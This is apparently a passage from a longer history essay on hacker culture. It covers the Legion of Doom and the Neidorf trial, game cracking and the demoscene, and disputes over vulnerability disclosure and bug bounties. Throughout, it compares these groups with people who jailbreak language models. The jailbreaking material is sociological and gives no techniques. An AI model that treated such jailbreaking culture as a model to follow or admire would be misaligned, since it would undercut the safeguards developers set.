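*Phrack* once defended the Legion of Doom by claiming that the damage its members had done was "None", apart from unpaid computer time and network charges. In the same passage, it acknowledged that members might have read people's credit histories and listened to their telephone calls. The defense was plainly self-serving because it didn't count invasions of privacy as damage.

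Donn Parker, a consultant who had spent 20 years interviewing what he called malicious hackers, told readers of *Communications of the ACM* that many of them "lie, cheat, exaggerate, and steal, as a matter of course". Eugene Spafford of Purdue University argued that people who were "just looking around" had caused considerable damage. Victims often cannot tell what an intruder did, so they may have to clean up as if the worst had happened. In a June 1989 prank, for example, somebody rerouted calls for a Florida probation office to a telephone sex line in New York, and BellSouth, the regional telephone company, put more than 40 employees on round-the-clock shifts for weeks to find out how.

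Richard Stallman, a programmer who had belonged to the MIT circle, took the opposite side in the debate. He held that unauthorised access harms nobody in itself and should not be a crime. He also argued that criminalising it backfires, because a young intruder who fears arrest won't talk to the people who could steer him towards useful work.

Parker's sample may have biased his view as much as loyalty biased the hackers' own. According to Denning, he called anyone who entered a system without permission a "malicious hacker", so his interviews could hardly show that some intruders meant no harm. The Secret Service observed hackers directly in 1988, when it secretly filmed Neidorf and others for 15 hours at SummerCon, a hacker convention in St. Louis. It recorded a few minors drinking beer and eating pizza. The footage is some evidence against a criminal conspiracy, but people who broke into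 computers elsewhere might not have done so at a party.

### What the sociologists found

Meyer concluded that most members of the underground were "colleagues" in a standard classification of deviant groups. They swapped advice and gossip but hacked alone, and only small circles worked together. Loyalty was weak, and arrested hackers often named others to avoid prosecution.

The thesis has an advantage over later interviews with hackers because the messages it draws on were written for other hackers, not for a researcher. But the boards rewarded boasting, and Meyer could not check most of what people claimed to have done. He also had ties to the underground. *A Postmodernist Interpretation of the Computer Underground* (Meyer and Thomas, 1990) gives special thanks to The Mentor and to both founders of *Phrack*.

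The British sociologist Paul Taylor questioned hackers directly for his book, Taylor (1999), *Hackers*. He interviewed people in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands between 1990 and 1993 and questioned others around the world by email. An editors' note to Taylor (1997), *Them and Us*, records that he had appealed for information in *Computer Underground Digest*, a newsletter that Meyer co-edited. Those who answered were readers of the newsletter who were willing to talk, so his sample probably favoured hackers who liked explaining themselves.

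Taylor also drew on his research for an article with Tim Jordan, *A Sociology of Hackers* (1998). Besides an interest in technology, they identified secrecy, anonymity, a constantly changing membership and the near absence of women as features of the hacking community. The motives hackers gave included curiosity, compulsion, boredom with ordinary life, a feeling of power, recognition from other hackers and the belief that they were doing the public a service by exposing weak security. Jordan and Taylor argued that hackers defined themselves partly against the computer security industry, whose members had similar skills and insisted just as firmly that they were different from hackers.

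Coleman, who did her early fieldwork among free software developers, questioned whether hackers share a single ethic. In *Hacker Practice* (2008), she and Alex Golub distinguished developers who give their code away, programmers who build encryption to protect privacy, and the underground that breaks into systems. All three groups value freedom but mean different things by it. This complicates any claim that jailbreakers inherited "the hacker ethic". A jailbreaker who publishes every prompt resembles a free software developer in some ways, while one who shares the best prompts only with a few friends behaves more like a Legion of Doom member.

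### The Neidorf case

In the summer of 1988 Robert Riggs, a Legion of Doom member called The Prophet, entered a BellSouth computer through an account with no password. He copied a document about the administration of Enhanced 911, the emergency telephone service, and stored it on a public computer system called Jolnet. In January 1989 he sent it to Neidorf, who cut it by more than half, removed the names, the telephone numbers and a notice forbidding disclosure, and published it in *Phrack* the following month.

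Telephone company security staff had known since the autumn of 1988 that the file was on Jolnet, but they did nothing until July 1989. BellSouth and Bellcore, the regional companies' joint research firm, then told the Secret Service that the theft was dangerous and urgent, without mentioning the nine-month wait.

On 15 January 1990 a failure spread through AT&T's long-distance network and disrupted more than 70 million calls over about nine hours. AT&T traced it to a bug in its own software. But Fry Guy had already told investigators that the Legion of Doom planned to attack the network on a public holiday, and 15 January was Martin Luther King Day. Three days later a Secret Service agent visited Neidorf, by then a student at the University of Missouri. He cooperated, but a grand jury still indicted him, and by June he faced ten felony counts with a maximum sentence of 65 years.

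The prosecution claimed that the document was a road map to the 911 system, that hackers could use it to disrupt emergency calls, and that it was worth $23,900. The figure also mattered legally, because the original charge of transporting stolen property across state lines required a value of at least $5,000.

The trial opened in Chicago on 23 July 1990. Neidorf's lawyer, Sheldon Zenner, showed a telephone company witness two pamphlets that Bellcore sold to the public for $13 and $21. The witness, who was responsible for the procedures in the stolen document, had never seen either pamphlet. She agreed that both contained more about the 911 system than *Phrack* had printed, and testified that BellSouth routinely stamped its new documents with a nondisclosure notice. Bruce Sterling's book *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992) adds, in *Part Four*, that Bellcore's free catalogue listed thousands of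 documents, which the company would send to anyone with a credit card.

Denning, who was in Chicago as an expert witness for the defence, and the computer scientist John Nagle then went through the file with the prosecutors paragraph by paragraph. Nagle pointed to published sources for its contents. The government dropped the charges on 27 July, four days after the trial opened. Neidorf and his family were left with $100,000 in costs.

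Parker thought Denning had told only the defence's side. He asked why Neidorf had removed the notice and the names if he believed the document was harmless, and he suspected that a jury would have convicted him if the trial had continued. That is a fair question about Neidorf's state of mind, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the text was. The edited version contained no passwords, dial-up numbers or descriptions of security flaws. Parker was more convincing when he said that the case had not established a right to publish such material. The judge had rejected Neidorf's free speech argument before the trial, and the charges collapsed because of the facts.

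Neither price measured the harm, because a document's price doesn't show how useful it is to an attacker. The harm depended on how much *Phrack* had added to what a hacker could already find, and judging by the evidence at trial, it had added almost nothing. BellSouth had other reasons to be upset, since the edited document proved that someone had been inside its computers. Owners tend to count the intrusion, the embarrassment and the worst thing a reader might do, while finders count the damage anyone can show. Anthropic and its critics had a similar argument in 2026 over the severity of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

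The prosecutors had relied for technical advice on employees of the telephone companies, the alleged victims. Denning thought that an opinion from neutral experts before the indictment might have prevented the trial.

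## Software crackers and the demoscene

Cracking means removing the copy protection from software. In the 1980s it was a hobby for thousands of teenagers, nearly all of them boys, who formed groups and raced to release a working copy of each new game. They signed their copies with a short animated introduction called a crack intro. Some came to care more about the intros than the games, and their work led to the demoscene, a subculture whose members compete in making real-time audiovisual programs, which is legal.

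### How crackers signed a game

Home computers such as the Apple II (1977) and the Commodore 64 (1982) loaded games from floppy disks or cassettes that people could copy at home. Software companies responded with copy protection, often by putting a deliberate error on the original disk that ordinary copying programs would not reproduce. The game checked for the error when it started and crashed if the error was missing. A cracker found the check in the game's code and removed it so that anybody could copy the game. A British teenager quoted in Wasiak's *‘Illegal Guys’* (2012), a history of European cracking groups, enjoyed breaking the protection and cared little about the program once he had it on tape.

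American crackers were adding "cracked by" and a handle to the title screens of Apple II games by 1981, sometimes with the deliberate misspelling "kracked". *Crack Intros* (Reunanen, Wasiak and Botz, 2015) reports that Commodore 64 groups in West Germany and the Netherlands took up the custom around 1983. One of these groups, JEDI, wrote "Electronic JEDI" beside the logo of the publisher Electronic Arts. Groups then moved the signature into a separate program that ran before the game, so they could reuse it. In 1984 German Cracking Service released one of the first of these programs with animation, in which the letters GCS came down from the top of the screen and split up before settling into place.

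By 1985 most intros had a black background, the group's logo, a few lines of fixed text and a message scrolling along the bottom. *If You Can Read This*, a history of the scrolling message, points out that crackers had borrowed their text layout from the title screens of early computer games.

Reunanen and colleagues counted what the messages contained in a sample of 50 Apple II screens and 100 Commodore 64 intros. All of the Apple II screens and 89 of the Commodore intros credited somebody for the crack. Greetings to other groups were rare on the Apple II but appeared in 64 of the Commodore intros, and eight intros ranked the groups they greeted. Some messages thanked or insulted other crackers. In 1990 a cracker called Antitrack, of the group Legend, used his message to tell the big software companies to start panicking. The following year, a writer in the disk magazine *Maggy* complained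 that greetings had turned into lists of "cool" groups, and that some people made contacts only to lengthen their own lists.

Wasiak regards handles as a custom rather than a disguise because they were nearly universal before the police took an interest in software pirates. Over a third of the Commodore intros in the sample even advertised for contacts. Hackers on the American boards were more guarded and typed a false telephone number when they logged in.

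### Racing to release, and who judged

In *New Scenes, New Markets*, the historian Albert (2020) writes that every group wanted to be the first to crack and circulate a new game. Somebody had to get hold of the game early, ideally before it reached the shops. A cracker removed the copy protection, and others made the graphics and music for the intro. Swappers then spread the result, by bulletin board in the United States and mostly by post in Europe. A Finnish swapper remembered sending the same disk to about a hundred people. Many swappers reused stamps to save money, which could get them into trouble with the post office.

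Crackers judged the quality of each other's releases. A release first had to work. In 1988 the magazine *Illegal* mocked a group called the Sharks for adding its own intro to somebody else's copy of *The Bard's Tale III* and breaking the game. Crackers despised this practice, known as recracking, even when the game still ran, because it claimed credit for another person's skill. A good release might also fix the publisher's bugs, squeeze a two-disk game onto one disk or offer the player unlimited lives.

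Groups expected people to freely copy the games they cracked but leave the intro unchanged. Albert compares the intro to a copyright notice. Groups also disapproved of selling cracked games, though several did so quietly through classified advertisements, usually under different names, to cover their costs.

Some groups tested newcomers. A German cracker called Weasel met a member of the group Frontline at a skate park and went to its weekly meeting at a Burger King. The group gave him a copy of *Ikari Warriors*, warned him that its copy protection was hard to break, and told him to crack it by the next meeting. He brought it back, and the group admitted him after its only cracker had inspected the work for a long time. Scene members used the word "lamer" for people who wanted to belong but broke the rules, not for ordinary players who only copied games. One insider traced the word to skateboarders.

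The business scholar Alf Rehn used the term "honor economies" for this kind of exchange in *The politics of contraband* (2004), an article on "warez", or pirated software. His thesis, *Electronic Potlatch*, is based on ethnographic research among later, online pirates and analyses their behaviour as competitive giving. A potlatch is a ceremonial feast, held by Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest, at which hosts gain standing by giving away their wealth. Eve (2020), a literary scholar who has studied the same pirates, also describes them as competing for prestige outside the money economy.

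*A Comment on "Warez D00dz" Culture*, a reply to the programmer Eric Raymond, disputes that this was a gift culture and calls it an economy of scarcity. Each description fits part of the evidence. A copied game costs almost nothing to give away, but only one group can release it first, and an early copy is worth more than a late one because the recipient can trade it. Albert found that crackers bartered new releases among themselves and left everyone else to wait.

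The rivalry may also have kept order. Chandra argues in *Order in the Warez Scene* that playful competition has allowed pirates to govern themselves for more than three decades, without pay and without outside law to settle their disputes.

### The intro leaves the game behind

Programmers competed over things they could measure, such as the number of colours on the screen, the size of the logo and the smoothness of its movement. They soon reached the official limits of the Commodore 64 and started looking for ways around them.

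The machine's picture had a wide border that could normally show only a single colour. In 1986 a Dutch group, the 1001 Crew, put graphics there. The video chip started drawing the lower border at a certain line of the screen, and that line came slightly earlier if the computer was set to show 24 rows of text instead of 25. A program could wait in 25-row mode until the chip had passed the earlier line, then switch to 24 rows before it reached the later one. Neither line then triggered the border, so the chip never drew it. The 1001 Crew released the result without a cracked game, and Reunanen and colleagues treat this as the point at which an intro became a demo.

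Drawing in the screen border took much the same skill as cracking, although no company had forbidden it. In both, the programmer studied a system closely and made it do something its designers had not intended.

Crackers had meanwhile begun to meet in person. One of the first "copy parties" took place in West Berlin in the summer of 1984, and its hosts, the Plutonium Crackers, kept the address secret because the secrecy felt like James Bond. Groups rented a school or a community centre for a weekend, brought their computers, copied each other's disks and often drank heavily. They also held contests for graphics, music and live cracking. When police in West Germany began raiding parties, crackers went to Venlo, just over the Dutch border, where they believed nobody would prosecute them. The Venlo Meeting ran 58 times between December 1987 and April 1994 and drew more than a thousand people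 at its peak.

### Why crackers turned to demos

Reunanen (2014) found that the shift from cracking to the demoscene lasted from about 1988 to 1995, and that it was slower and less flattering than the usual story, in which crackers became interested in art and gave up piracy. The study, *How Those Crackers Became Us Demosceners*, draws on disk magazines and interviews with six veterans.

Fear of the police was one reason crackers turned to making demos. A contributor to the magazine *Sex'n'Crime* wrote in 1989 that many people had started coding demos, or gone legal altogether, because "the police was cleaning Germany". The industry's campaigners were also hunting for pirates. The German lawyer Günter von Gravenreuth posed as "Tanja", a girl who wanted to swap software, and wrote to crackers at the addresses they had printed in their intros. The legal danger was smaller than rumoured, though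 still enough to frighten a teenager with only one computer. Albert notes that European Community law did not require member states to protect software by copyright until 1993, and that where such laws already existed, most cases ended in a house search, dropped charges or a modest fine.

Players and publishers were also abandoning the Commodore 64, which left its crackers with fewer new games to crack. Many moved to the Amiga, a newer machine, while others left the scene for jobs, university or families. Newcomers had no stake in the older crackers' reputations. In 1992, one demo maker told the magazine *Imphobia*, "I have no favorite crack groups, I dislike all of them."

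Reunanen suspects that younger demo makers exaggerated the break with piracy because it let them decide what counted as an achievement. Some early groups, such as Horizon, had never cracked anything, while many swappers kept mailing demos and pirated games in the same envelope well into the 1990s. One veteran, Bacchus, had never heard of a swapper who traded only legal software. Reunanen belongs to the demoscene, and some old crackers treated him as an outsider, so the crackers' side of the story may still be incomplete.

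### Demo parties and recognition

In the early 1990s, large public events such as The Party in Denmark (1991) and Assembly in Finland (1992) replaced small meetings. At these events, groups submit their work before a deadline, the organisers show it on a big screen, and the audience votes. Juries sometimes choose the finalists or award separate prizes. The Scene.org Awards, which began in 2003, used a jury for every category except the public's favourite.

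Many contests limit the size of the program. In December 2000 the German group Farbrausch won such a competition at The Party with *fr-08: .the .product*, an 11-minute trip through three-dimensional scenes with music, in a 64-kilobyte file, smaller than most single photographs. Farbrausch saved space by storing instructions for producing the surfaces and sounds. The viewer's computer carried out these instructions when the program started.

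The games industry, once the crackers' victim, later began recruiting these programmers. According to GamesRadar's *Let's get cracking*, studios often hire visual effects programmers from the demoscene, and the designer Will Wright called it a major inspiration for his game *Spore*. Wasiak writes that former crackers ran Team 17, which made *Worms*, and Core Design, which made *Tomb Raider*.

Governments eventually gave the demoscene more formal approval. Finland put it on its national inventory of intangible cultural heritage in 2020, Germany and Poland followed in 2021, and the Netherlands did so in 2023. Countries keep these inventories under a UNESCO convention, separately from UNESCO's own international lists.

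### A contest without an opponent

Phreaks and hackers also earned their status from one another, but those who moved into lawful work did so because a telephone company hired them. Demo makers created their own lawful competition, with rules and judges from their own ranks, and didn't need money from software companies to run it. Individual demo makers got jobs later. Companies and police helped push people out of cracking but offered them no alternative.

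It helped that making a demo can be difficult without being forbidden. A size limit of 64 kilobytes is a challenge for programmers, and anyone can check whether a demo meets it. Old hardware also sets fixed limits. The Commodore 64 doesn't change, so a programmer can try to outdo a trick from 1986 on the same machine.

Jailbreakers would find this harder to copy. Developers can change a chatbot at any time, and the organiser of an AI red-teaming contest usually chooses the target and defines success. An openly released model that nobody updates would be closer to a Commodore 64. Jailbreakers could attack it for years and compare their results, but they would still need a goal that was hard to reach and harmless to publish.

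The demoscene gave some crackers another way to compete, but others still would not switch. Wasiak argues that much of cracking's appeal to teenage boys was its supposed illegality, which no demo party could offer. Piracy also continued after the demoscene split from cracking, and new groups took it onto the internet in the 1990s.

### How close is the likeness to jailbreaking?

A jailbreaker's post can look a lot like a crack intro. It names the target and carries a handle, and it may taunt the company as Antitrack did. Jailbreakers race to break a new model, much as crackers raced to release a new game. Reunanen and colleagues found Apple II crackers describing games as "unlocked" or "liberated", and Pliny the Liberator announces in capital letters that a model has been "liberated". Online pirates replaced the animated intro with the NFO file, a small text file that accompanies each release.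 Its decorated text looks even more like a post on X.

Much of this could have arisen independently. Anyone who wants credit has to sign their work, and a race is likely wherever only the first success attracts much attention. The stylised text and the talk of liberation are more likely to have been borrowed, because neither has much practical use. Even so, pirates' slang and odd spellings had spread through online games and forums long before 2022, and people who call the activity "jailbreaking" could easily come to talk of liberation without the influence of crackers.

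The two groups also differ in what they share. Crackers gave away the game but, in Albert's words, "zealously hid" their programming tricks from rivals and the public. They could do this because players didn't need to know the method to enjoy the game. Jailbreakers normally can't share a jailbreak without revealing the prompt, which lets the developer fix the flaw, whereas a publisher could do nothing about the cracked copies people already had.

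Groups also mattered more to crackers than to jailbreakers. None of the 100 Commodore 64 intros came from a person working alone, whereas a single jailbreaker can find a flaw, announce it and take all the credit.

There is no documented case of anyone moving from the demoscene, or from the cracking groups before it, into jailbreaking language models. Somebody may well have done so, since the crackers of 1986 were only in their fifties when ChatGPT appeared, and handles could hide their pasts. Without a documented case, the only known connection is a resemblance, with perhaps some borrowed vocabulary.

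## Security researchers and software companies: from open conflict to paid reports

In 1993, someone who found a security flaw in a commercial program could report it to the company or CERT/CC, but had no say in when it would be fixed and could not expect to be paid. In 2016, more than 1,400 people signed up to attack the US Department of Defense's websites for money, with its permission. Hackers helped bring about this change by publishing flaws until software companies had to respond. Many of these hackers went to work for the companies they had embarrassed, whereas the crackers who became demo makers had walked away from the games industry.

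### Bugtraq and the case for publishing

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public email list about security flaws, on 5 November 1993. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* contrasts Bugtraq with CERT/CC, whose staff processed each report and sometimes removed details before issuing a vague advisory. Bugtraq had no moderator at first, so a report reached every subscriber as soon as somebody posted it. The first message in its archive discussed a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the sender for giving the information "without a bunch of legal noise".

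People wrote to the list from addresses at NASA and universities as well as from hackers' own domains. A hacker who posted something accurate could win the respect of a system administrator who would never have passed the quiz on an underground board. Goerzen and Coleman think this mixing is how some hackers came to call themselves "security researchers". Chasin began moderating the list in June 1995 because of "the ridiculous amount of noise", and moderation later helped keep out stolen credit card numbers and the occasional booby-trapped exploit.

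Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers already knew many of the flaws, so publication mostly informed defenders. They also believed that companies ignored private reports and acted only when embarrassed. Opponents replied that attackers read Bugtraq too, and some called the pressure on companies extortion. Coordinated disclosure keeps the threat of publication in case the company does nothing. *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, by the security research firm Securosis, acknowledges both that full disclosure helps criminals and that many vendors would neglect security without the threat of it.

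### L0pht and the Cult of the Dead Cow

Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. In March 1997 a free software developer, Jeremy Allison, released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access to a Windows NT computer copy its list of scrambled passwords. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and advised customers to protect their administrator accounts. An intruder did need that access first, but because people reuse passwords, an intruder who unscrambled the list from one machine might get into others.

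L0pht supplied a program, L0phtCrack, to do the unscrambling. The group had formed in 1992 in a room in Boston's South End where, according to Decipher's oral history *We got to be cool about this*, two founders' wives made and sold hats. In the summer of 1997, the group announced a new version of L0phtCrack in a long post headed "Windows NT rantings from the L0pht", which mixed insults with technical details.

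Microsoft had already tried talking to its critics that July, when some of its employees met three of the loudest for dinner in Las Vegas between the hacker conferences Black Hat and DEF CON. One of the three, Yobie Benjamin, thought the dinner was a good first effort. Another, Peiter Zatko of L0pht, known as Mudge, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes because the Microsoft people were "so not getting it".

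On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht testified under their handles to a US Senate committee about computer security. They said they could make the internet unusable within 30 minutes. They did not demonstrate this, so the hearing is better evidence of their standing than of how vulnerable the internet was. Phreaks' handles had earned them respect only from other phreaks, but Congress accepted testimony from L0pht's members under theirs.

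The Cult of the Dead Cow, a hacker group that shared members with L0pht, preferred showmanship. At DEF CON that August it released Back Orifice, whose name is a pun on Microsoft's BackOffice software. Anyone who got the program onto a Windows computer could easily control the machine remotely. The group described it as a remote administration tool. It made the weakness of Windows obvious to people who would never read Bugtraq, but it also let almost anyone attack a computer, whereas exploiting a flaw from its published details takes some skill.

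Goerzen and Coleman treat such stunts as part of how hackers became respectable. The summary of their full report, *Wearing Many Hats*, credits the change to two efforts during the 1990s. Hackers negotiated norms for publishing flaws, and they changed their public image through publicity, work with journalists and the terms black, white and grey hat. These terms rank hackers by their willingness to break the law. As jobs appeared, some hackers dropped their handles. One told the researchers that they had also begun using their given name to take credit for their work, because they hoped for a career in the industry. L0pht joined a security company, @stake, in 2000.

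### Microsoft and "information anarchy"

In 2001 a series of worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, did billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed the people who had published the flaws. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for an attack without regard to who might use them. He noted that every worm exploited a flaw for which such instructions were widely available, and that some used the same file names and code as the published instructions.

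Culp then answered three arguments for publication. Supporters said it helped administrators protect their networks, but he replied that an administrator needs only the fix, just as someone can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. They also said it would frighten users into action, yet few people had installed the patches that vendors had issued, in some cases a year before the worms struck. To the argument that publication put pressure on vendors, he replied that if openness always led to attacks, companies would find other ways to protect their customers. He wanted finders to work with the vendor until a patch was ready, then publish the flaw's effects and the remedy but not instructions for exploiting it.

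The matching code is good evidence that publication made the worms easier to write. It doesn't show how many worms there would have been without publication, and Culp conceded that clever criminals would still write them. His evidence about patches is a weaker answer to the claim that publicity forces companies to act. Microsoft and the other vendors had fixed these flaws, but the publicity he complained about may have sped up some of those fixes.

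The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), whose title is itself critical of Microsoft, reported that large companies and security vendors liked Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it. Schneier (2001) reported in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that Culp had followed the essay with a new industry coalition to put the idea into practice. A researcher calling himself HellNbak proposed a protest in which experts would flood vendors with bug reports. Webster (2001), in *'White Hat' Hackers Threaten Information Anarchy*, quotes his wish to show the world "what information could just as easily have stayed in the underground".

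Some critics of full disclosure had nothing to do with Microsoft's products. Marcus Ranum, who ran a security company, complained at the 2000 Black Hat conference that people were looking for many flaws "for the purpose of being disclosed". Heiser (2001), in *Deconstructing the Myths Behind the Full-Disclosure Debate*, agreed from his own observation. SecurityFocus' *It's Time to Be Responsible* similarly accused many finders of caring more about the esteem of being first than about the consequences. These critics were describing the same pursuit of status that drove crackers to race each other, and they were probably right about some people. A finder's vanity doesn't make a flaw any less real, though it may affect how much they publish and how soon.

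In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told staff that security was the company's highest priority. Microsoft then hired several colleagues of its former critics, including Window Snyder of @stake, who started BlueHat, a conference where hackers spoke to Microsoft's engineers. A member of L0pht summed up the policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Goerzen and Coleman attribute the change to years of public criticism, but they rely heavily on interviews with the hackers who had criticised the company. Gates made his announcement only months after the worms, which had cost Microsoft's customers money and given them another reason to complain.

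### Does disclosure speed up patching?

Economists have tried to test both sides' claims. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found some support for each: when a flaw was made public immediately, vendors responded quickly, but attacks also became more frequent.

A later paper by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment if it had not yet done so. Disclosure multiplied that likelihood by nearly two and a half. This doesn't mean that patches arrived two and a half times sooner, because the wait also depends on how likely a patch was to begin with. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code secret.

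These results are hard to interpret because flaws were not assigned to public or private disclosure at random. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data the researchers had released on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In a simple comparison, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors dealt with those first.

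Shape of Code then adjusted for severity, year and type of vendor, and concluded that patches took about 35% longer after private disclosure. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. A revised model put the average at 63%. But the first model explained only about 15% of the variation in the data, and the revised model 23%.

The direction of the result is also unclear. The reanalysis uses a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient normally means that the event, here a patch, comes sooner. The published coefficient for private disclosure is positive. On the usual reading, the blog's own average implies that patches came sooner after private reports, as the simple comparison also showed, and the effect reverses between 2001 and 2003. The reanalysis is too shaky to support or overturn the paper by Arora and colleagues.

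All of these data also come from before 2004, when few programs updated themselves and hardly any company paid for reports. Publicity probably hurried vendors at the time and led to some extra attacks, but these data don't show how much it hurries vendors now.

### Michael Lynn and "No More Free Bugs"

Even researchers who waited for a fix could get into trouble. In July 2005, Michael Lynn of Internet Security Systems was due to show the Black Hat conference that attackers could run their own code on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. His employer had told Cisco about the flaw he used, and Cisco had fixed it in April. The two companies still decided to stop the talk, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books.

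Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway on 27 July, leaving out the details an attacker would need to reproduce the attack. Cisco and his former employer sued the same day. He settled the next day and agreed not to discuss the material again, but people were already sharing the slides online. The lawsuit probably brought the talk many more readers than the conference alone would have. Lynn had mostly met Culp's standard, since a patch was available and he had withheld those details. He and Cisco disagreed about who could decide when to tell the public that Cisco's routers were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

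Other researchers objected to working for nothing. According to the Christian Science Monitor, someone who found a flaw in the mid-2000s could expect a thankful email from the vendor and bragging rights on internet forums. In March 2009, at the CanSecWest conference in Vancouver, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced that they would give vendors "No More Free Bugs". They argued that vendors paid their own staff to find flaws, so outsiders who did the same skilled work, and ran a legal risk as well, should be paid too. Miller had already described in 2007 how hard it was to sell a flaw legally. Researchers could take part in the protest by keeping quiet about a flaw or selling it to someone else, and the protest carried no threat of full disclosure.

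### How bug bounties began

A company that runs a bounty publishes a list of the systems people may attack, the methods they may not use and the rewards for different kinds of flaw. A finder, usually called a bug hunter, sends in a report, and somebody checks that the flaw is real and new. The first person to report it gets the money, and anyone who reports it later usually gets nothing. Many companies leave the administration to a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which recruits hunters, filters their reports and charges the client. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes these firms as making money from their position between researchers and clients.

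Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered the first well-known bug bounty in the mid-1990s. Its reward of $500 was still roughly the going rate in 2010, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*. Google then set its top reward at $1,337 because the digits spell "leet", hacker slang for elite. The choice showed bounty hunters that Google knew its audience. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, soon raised its reward to $3,000.

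Microsoft was slower to pay for reports, partly because its security address already received 250,000 to 300,000 emails a year from people reporting flaws for free. Katie Moussouris, a former penetration tester who worked there, had to persuade executives that paying could still be worthwhile. She began with a contest, the BlueHat Prize, which paid out $260,000 in 2012 for new ways to block attacks.

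In June 2013 Microsoft announced three rewards. It offered up to $100,000 for a new technique that got past the defences built into Windows, and up to $50,000 more for an idea that would stop such a technique. The third reward, of up to $11,000, covered flaws in a test version of the browser Internet Explorer 11 and lasted 30 days. Other buyers seldom paid for flaws in unfinished software, so Microsoft could get reports early without outbidding them. It paid six people a total of $28,000 for flaws in the browser, and in October it gave the British researcher James Forshaw the first $100,000.

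### Hack the Pentagon

The US government ran its first bug bounty from April to May 2016. The Department of Defense hired HackerOne to organise it, partly because hackers already trusted the firm. U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* explains that some hackers feared the government would use their personal details to build a database of hackers. Participants had to agree to background checks, and in return they got explicit permission to attack certain public websites.

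The first report arrived after 13 minutes. The Department of Defense counted 1,410 participants, about 250 of whom submitted a total of 1,189 reports. Of these, 138 described real flaws and were not duplicates. Reviewers had to read more than a thousand other reports to find them. The pilot cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the hackers, or roughly $540 for each valid flaw.

Officials estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million and might have found fewer flaws. The department never signed such a contract, so the $1 million is its own guess, and the $150,000 figure excludes the time of the staff who made the repairs. The claim that an audit might have found fewer flaws is more persuasive, since earlier penetration tests had missed all 138.

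Moussouris, who advised on the programme, thought the department should not have started with cash bounties. She wanted organisations to learn to trace a flaw to its cause, repair it and test the repair before they paid outsiders to report more. The department did keep a team ready to fix flaws as they came in. It also drafted a policy under which anyone could legally report a flaw in its systems, whether or not a bounty was running. That permission would have mattered more than the $540 to someone like Engressia, whose fault reports had led to his arrest.

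### Piecework

Goerzen and Coleman describe the hackers who got careers. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers who work for bounties and found that their work was closer to piecework. Companies pay by the bug, each sets its own conditions for paying, and hunters lack the job security and access of a company's own security staff. Ellis and Stevens worry that badly designed bounties let a company keep releasing faulty software and rely on a global pool of insecure workers to find the flaws afterwards.

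The money is also very unevenly spread. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), published by the security company Trail of Bits, cites research by Ellis, Moussouris and others in which a small number of hunters submitted the most and best reports and took the largest share of the rewards. HackerOne meanwhile advertised more than 300,000 registered users. Headline offers such as Apple's $1 million are not typical of what most people earn. Popular Science put the usual payment for a flaw at around $250, while HackerOne's co-founder gave an average of about $500 for flaws of medium severity.

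Whether paying $250 is exploitation depends on who earns it and what else they could do. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, says that many of its hunters are men aged 18 to 25 in places such as India, South America and the Philippines, where the money goes further. In a 2022 HackerOne survey reported by Computer Weekly, 70% of respondents hacked part-time alongside another job. For them a bounty may be a paid hobby. The charge of exploitation is stronger for hunters who depend on the income, because they can work on a flaw for a week and earn nothing if somebody else reports it first.

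Payment seems to have attracted people with different motives from the early Bugtraq posters, or at least people who describe their motives differently. In the same survey, 79% said they hacked to learn, 72% for money and 59% for fun, but only 28% for fame or recognition. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, 159 hunters rated how much various factors mattered to them. Pay and learning ranked highest. Reputation ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers.

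Both surveys asked people who had already chosen bounties, so they leave out anyone who would rather announce a flaw publicly than be paid for it. Respondents may also be reluctant to admit wanting fame. Still, fun and learning have persisted as motives much more than the wish for recognition has since contracts arrived. Whether people report flaws also depends on having somewhere to send the report. Half of HackerOne's respondents had at some point found a flaw and not reported it. According to FOSSlife's *Ethical Hacking Insights from HackerOne Report*, the most common reason, cited by 42%, was the lack of an official way to do so.

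### Reports written by AI

Bounties rest on the assumption that writing a plausible report takes some work. Language models removed most of that work, and by 2025 open-source maintainers were receiving long, confidently worded reports of flaws that did not exist.

One of the projects affected was curl, a program for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its bounty began in April 2019 and, according to the software company Pinggy, paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. That was a good return for a small team, but as bad reports multiplied, the team had to spend its time disproving them.

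Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried milder measures first. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that he added a question about whether people had used AI. Three or four said yes, and then everyone stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. Bans and shaming depend on people valuing the name they post under, as the hackers on the old boards did, and someone who sends in machine-written reports in the hope that one will pay has no reputation to protect.

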